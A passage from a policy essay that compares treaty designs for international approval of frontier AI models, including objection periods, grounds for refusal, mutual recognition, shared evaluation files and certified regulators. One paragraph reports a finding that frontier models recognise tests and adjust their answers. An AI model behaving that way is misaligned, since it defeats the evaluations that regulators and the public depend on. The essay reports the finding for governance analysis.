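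When the developer adds tools to a model, the body decides whether to retest it, and each state may reconsider whether to admit it. A state outside the treaty can admit a refused model or host the company that made it, and the members can respond only by closing their markets to that company.

### Approval unless a state objects in time

In this design, the body's clearance takes effect in every member state after, say, 30 days, unless a state objects on a listed ground. If one does, arbitrators decide for all members. The EU's decentralised procedure for medicines works much like this, and the only ground for objection is "serious risk to public health". Under a simpler version in EU food law, a company that wants to sell a traditional food from outside the EU notifies the Commission, and the member states and the EU's food safety agency have four months to raise reasoned safety objections.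 If nobody objects, the Commission authorises the food.

A list of the permitted grounds for refusing deployment would appeal to developers who now face refusals on unstated grounds. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases "based on unspecified criteria". The group is campaigning for federal legislation, and its claim is hard to check because the American framework is secret.

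In the example, Britain objects on day 20 and attaches its test method. The arbitrators repeat the test, and the developer fixes the model or loses access to all the markets. Barbados could not have made this objection itself, and its silence would have counted as consent, so British testers have protected Barbadian hospitals.

China can also delay an American model by objecting, even if it loses the arbitration. If arbitration takes 60 days after the 30-day window, the model reaches Chinese users three months late, about as long as Anthropic took to replace Mythos 5. If an objection held up release in every state, China could delay an American product worldwide. An objection should therefore suspend the model only in the objecting state, unless the arbitrators immediately find that the danger looks real or the developer plans to publish the weights. Arbitrators also can't make Chinese networks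 carry an American service. They could at most let the United States withdraw similar access from Chinese developers, as the World Trade Organization does in trade disputes.

Each large update would open a new window for objections. A developer with four such updates a year would spend 120 days waiting, not counting any arbitration. A state outside the treaty has no right to object, though it could pass its evidence to a member.

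### Can the ground for objecting be tight enough?

As a ground for refusal, "serious risk to public safety" would cover nearly every model, because nearly all of them can write convincing fraudulent emails. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggested a similar phrase, "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects", to decide which foreign companies British law should reach. A broad phrase suits that purpose, but a ground for refusal should be narrower.

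Medicines regulators tightened their own phrase by naming outcomes such as death or a stay in hospital. That helps less with AI, because a person usually has to decide to misuse the model before anyone dies. A tighter clause would have to describe the help that the model gives that person. Drafters might try this wording:

*A state may object if it shows, by a test that another authority can repeat, that the model gives a person without specialist training substantially more help in making a weapon of mass casualties, or in disabling hospitals, power or water supplies, than that person could get from models available on a fixed earlier date.*

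Requiring a repeatable test excludes political objections and unsupported assertions. In June, the comparison with other models would have defeated an objection to Fable 5 based on its hacking demonstration, if Anthropic is right that eight other models could produce the same one. The comparison date has to be fixed, because comparing each model with its newest rivals would let each be slightly more dangerous than the last without any of them ever failing.

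"Substantially more help" would be hard to prove. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that lacks a tested ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that has it is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to guide a beginner through laboratory work. Righetti would prefer tests whose results would persuade policymakers on their own, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Such a trial would take far longer than 30 days, so an objecting state would more likely bring question-and-answer scores, and the arbitrators would have to argue about what they mean. The members could reduce this argument by agreeing in advance which scores count as proof.

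Objectors can also prove their case more easily than the people who clear a model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that evaluations can show that an ability is present but cannot prove that it is absent, and that frontier models can recognise tests, with up to 80% accuracy, and adjust their answers. If Britain can repeatedly elicit an ability, that is therefore better evidence than a hundred failed attempts by the body. Scholefield and colleagues also cite Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe. If the treaty adopted that rule, an objecting state would only need to find a gap in the developer's evidence, which a rival could always do.

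Loss of human control doesn't fit the draft clause, because there is no accepted way to measure it. Adding it in general terms would again allow almost any objection. The treaty could instead list conduct that outsiders can check, such as a developer skipping a test it had declared, hiding an incident or refusing access to evaluators. Grounds for objecting can probably be defined narrowly enough for weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and for loss of control if they cover only the developer's conduct. "Public safety" is too broad, and the outcome would depend mostly on who the arbitrators were.

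### Automatic acceptance of lower-risk releases

Members could also treat small changes and new models differently, as the FAA and EASA do with aircraft. They would automatically accept lower-risk releases, such as a cheaper version of a model already on sale. Each state would validate new frontier models, published weights and new tools, but could test only subjects it had listed in advance, like aviation's safety emphasis items.

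Stauffacher proposes a similar arrangement for technical matters, in which states accept each other's certificates that a product meets a standard. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) would build on IAF and ILAC, two international accreditation networks. National accreditation bodies in these networks vet each other, so each can trust certificates and test reports from the certifiers and laboratories that another has approved. According to the paper, companies would welcome this because certified systems would enter foreign markets more easily. But accreditation shows that a laboratory can apply a written standard competently, and evaluators have no agreed standard for testing whether a model helps with pathogens. The networks could start with subjects where standards are more mature, such as data centre security.

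The model in the example is new, so it goes to validation. Britain has listed refusal of hacking requests as a subject it checks, finds the hole and keeps the model out. Nobody can overrule a state on a subject it has listed, so the dispute ends when the developer satisfies Britain or gives up the British market. Barbados can list hospital network safety but can't test it, so the body would have to run the test for it or let it adopt Britain's result. China might list forty subjects. The treaty could limit each state to ten and require it to publish them six months ahead, but China could still choose ten that American models usually fail, including political content.

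Adding the new tools would send the model back to validation, while routine updates would reach all members at once. Developers would have an incentive to split a large change into several small ones, so the body should compare each update with the last validated version, not with the version just before it. The body should also classify the updates itself, because a developer or its home government would be tempted to call every update routine. A state outside the treaty could accept the body's certificates without paying for them, but it couldn't list subjects or ask for the files.

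### Each state decides from a shared file

Under reliance, each state makes its own decision using a shared file of reports from the international body and any national testers. Caputo and colleagues recommended that Britain rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible and keep the power to act directly in an emergency, but two years later Britain still has no law that provides for this.

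Cancer drugs provide the best-measured example. The FDA started Project Orbis in 2019, and regulators from Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland take part. A company files with several of them at about the same time, and the reviewers discuss the drug in joint calls and share reports under confidentiality agreements. A regulator that receives the application within about 30 days of the FDA can review it alongside the FDA. One that receives it after FDA approval gets the FDA's finished reports.

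In the first year of Orbis, companies filed 60 applications for 16 projects, and the regulators granted 38 approvals. Companies filed with partner regulators a median of 0.6 months after filing with the FDA. The partners took a median of 4.4 months to approve a drug, and the FDA took 4.2. Most of the time saved therefore comes from earlier filing, since companies normally apply much later in Canada or Australia. The comparison overstates the benefit of Orbis, because companies and regulators choose urgent drugs for it.

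A country without expert reviewers still has to choose whose report to trust. The World Health Organization (WHO) helps by assessing national medicines regulators and publishing a list of those it considers reliable. The first three, from Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland, were listed in October 2023. By August 2025 the list had 39 agencies from 37 countries, 30 of which belong to the EU's medicines system. A listing saves time only if other governments act on it. Governments that take part in a separate WHO procedure for sharing assessment reports aim to decide within 90 days of receiving one. An equivalent list for AI would be very short, but it would give Barbadian officials a better starting point than the developer's own claims.

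In the example, Britain adds its finding to the file and decides for itself. Barbados now has a clearance from the body and a British report that contradicts it. Its officials might reasonably follow the British, but they would need enough expertise to see that the later test outweighs the earlier one. China is entitled to the file too, and here the comparison with Orbis fails, because a British report on how to get past the refusals would give hackers instructions, and the American government would not want China to have it. The members would probably share the full file among allies and give everyone else a summary.

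Even allies may stop sharing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that the network of national safety institutes has weakened because the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments. Developers may also decline to take part. Caputo and colleagues propose offering free evaluations to developers who publish their weights, since these developers often have little money for testing and a regulator can't easily hold them responsible for what others do with their models.

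Under this design each state can block a release only in its own market, so nobody can stop a dangerous release elsewhere, and two governments may go on disagreeing about the same model. The treaty could at least require a state that departs from the body's findings to publish its reasons. ICAO has a similar rule for states that depart from its standards, and Völkerrechtsblog credits it with creating a habit of compliance that depends on other states watching. Updates are a weak point, because Barbados might rely on a report written before the developer added new tools. Each report should name the version tested, and the developer should have to tell every member when the model changes. A state outside the treaty can use whatever the members publish.

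### Certifying regulators instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would write minimum standards and certify states. It would check that a state had put the standards into its law and could enforce them. It would leave individual models and their developers to national regulators.

To earn a certificate, a state might have to license the development and release of models trained with more than 10^24 operations, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Data centres would have to refuse computing power to unlicensed firms. One model for certification is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that assesses countries' measures against money laundering and puts countries with weak measures on a grey or black list.

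The members would enforce the standards by banning imports of goods if anyone in the supply chain had used AI from an uncertified state. A Barbadian company that built accounting software on a model from an uncertified state could not sell it in any member state that had adopted the ban. Members could also refuse to export advanced chips to uncertified states.

A stronger version would make these bans a condition of certification. Punishing a state that breaks a treaty normally takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to the others. If every member had already written the ban into its law, the punishment would follow by default unless governments made the effort to prevent it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this version could unravel if a few large markets left. They also expect software imports to be harder to control than physical goods. They think the bans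 would be compatible with trade law, which has exceptions for protecting life and national security, as long as they aren't disguised protectionism.

In the example, the American regulator approves the model, and because the United States has a certificate, members may import it. Britain can still refuse it, because the standards are only a minimum. Trager and colleagues cite Britain's decision in 2015 to stop flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh after a Russian charter flight from there crashed. Barbados could ask the organisation's staff to monitor AI firms on its territory, a service the proposal offers to states that can't afford their own regulator. But Barbados has no frontier developers to monitor, so its safety would depend on officials in Washington.

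China would have to concede the least under this design. Chinese officials would inspect Chinese developers, and foreigners would see only how well the officials did the inspections. Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement partly to stop inspectors from carrying technical secrets to rival countries. China and the United States would both find it harder to accept foreign testers in their laboratories.

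The organisation has no suitable response to the British finding. Its main sanction is to withdraw a state's certificate, which would close the members' markets to every American model and to products built on them. Governments would be unlikely to do that over one flaw. A grey list would be a milder warning, and FATF's record is encouraging. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, although Trager and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell. A dispute over a certificate would presumably go to the organisation's governing board, so the board's membership would matter a great deal. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology.

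Updates would be simple, because the American regulator would handle them without an international step. This design would also put more pressure on outsiders than any other here, but only if the outsiders needed the members' markets more than the members needed the outsiders' products. If the United States stayed out, thirty states that applied the import ban would cut themselves off from software built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and their own hospitals and banks would probably suffer first.

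Parts of the idea have returned since 2025, mostly without the import ban. In May 2026 OpenAI supported a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In June Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked the G7 summit for an American-led standards body. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) replied that such standards would need enforcement comparable to FATF's blacklist. In September Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, as The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* reports. Regroup Playbook also prefers the aviation model, in which national regulators apply common rules. But it would leave export controls to smaller groups of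 countries, giving up one of the two measures that Trager and colleagues rely on.

Enforcement remains the least developed part. SiliconANGLE (2026) calls it the open question in a July proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, because outsiders can see little of what happens in the data centres where developers train frontier models. Trager's institute, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is studying how governments could verify AI agreements.

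### The designs compared

Drafters could combine some of these designs, for example by making refusals binding for weapons hazards and using a shared file for everything else. The table lists each design separately, along with the two pure forms, a single authorisation and national approval in each state.

| Design | Who can keep a model out | How a dispute ends | What happens at an update | What an outside state can do |
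|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single authorisation | The body, for all members | The body re-examines the model, or a common court rules if the treaty creates one | The body decides for all members | Admit a model the body refused |
| Binding refusals, optional approvals | The body for all members, and each state for itself | A second team re-examines the body's refusal, and nobody reviews a state's own | The body decides whether to test again, and states may reconsider | Admit a refused model or host its developer |
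| Approval unless a state objects | The body for all members, and an objecting state until arbitration ends | Arbitrators decide for all members | A new period for objections opens | Pass evidence to a member |
| Automatic acceptance of lower-risk releases | The body for all members, and each state on its listed subjects | The state that listed the subject decides | Routine updates enter every market, and large ones go back to validation | Accept the certificates with no say in them |
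| Shared file | Each state for itself | States may go on disagreeing | Each state has to notice and reconsider | Use the published reports |
| Certified regulators | The home regulator, and any state with stricter rules of its own | The organisation's board rules on the state's certificate, not on the model | The home regulator decides | Trade with members only if it earns a certificate, or if they can't do without its products |
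| National approval in each state | Each state for itself | National courts decide | Each state reviews the update if it has the staff | Decide for itself, as members do |
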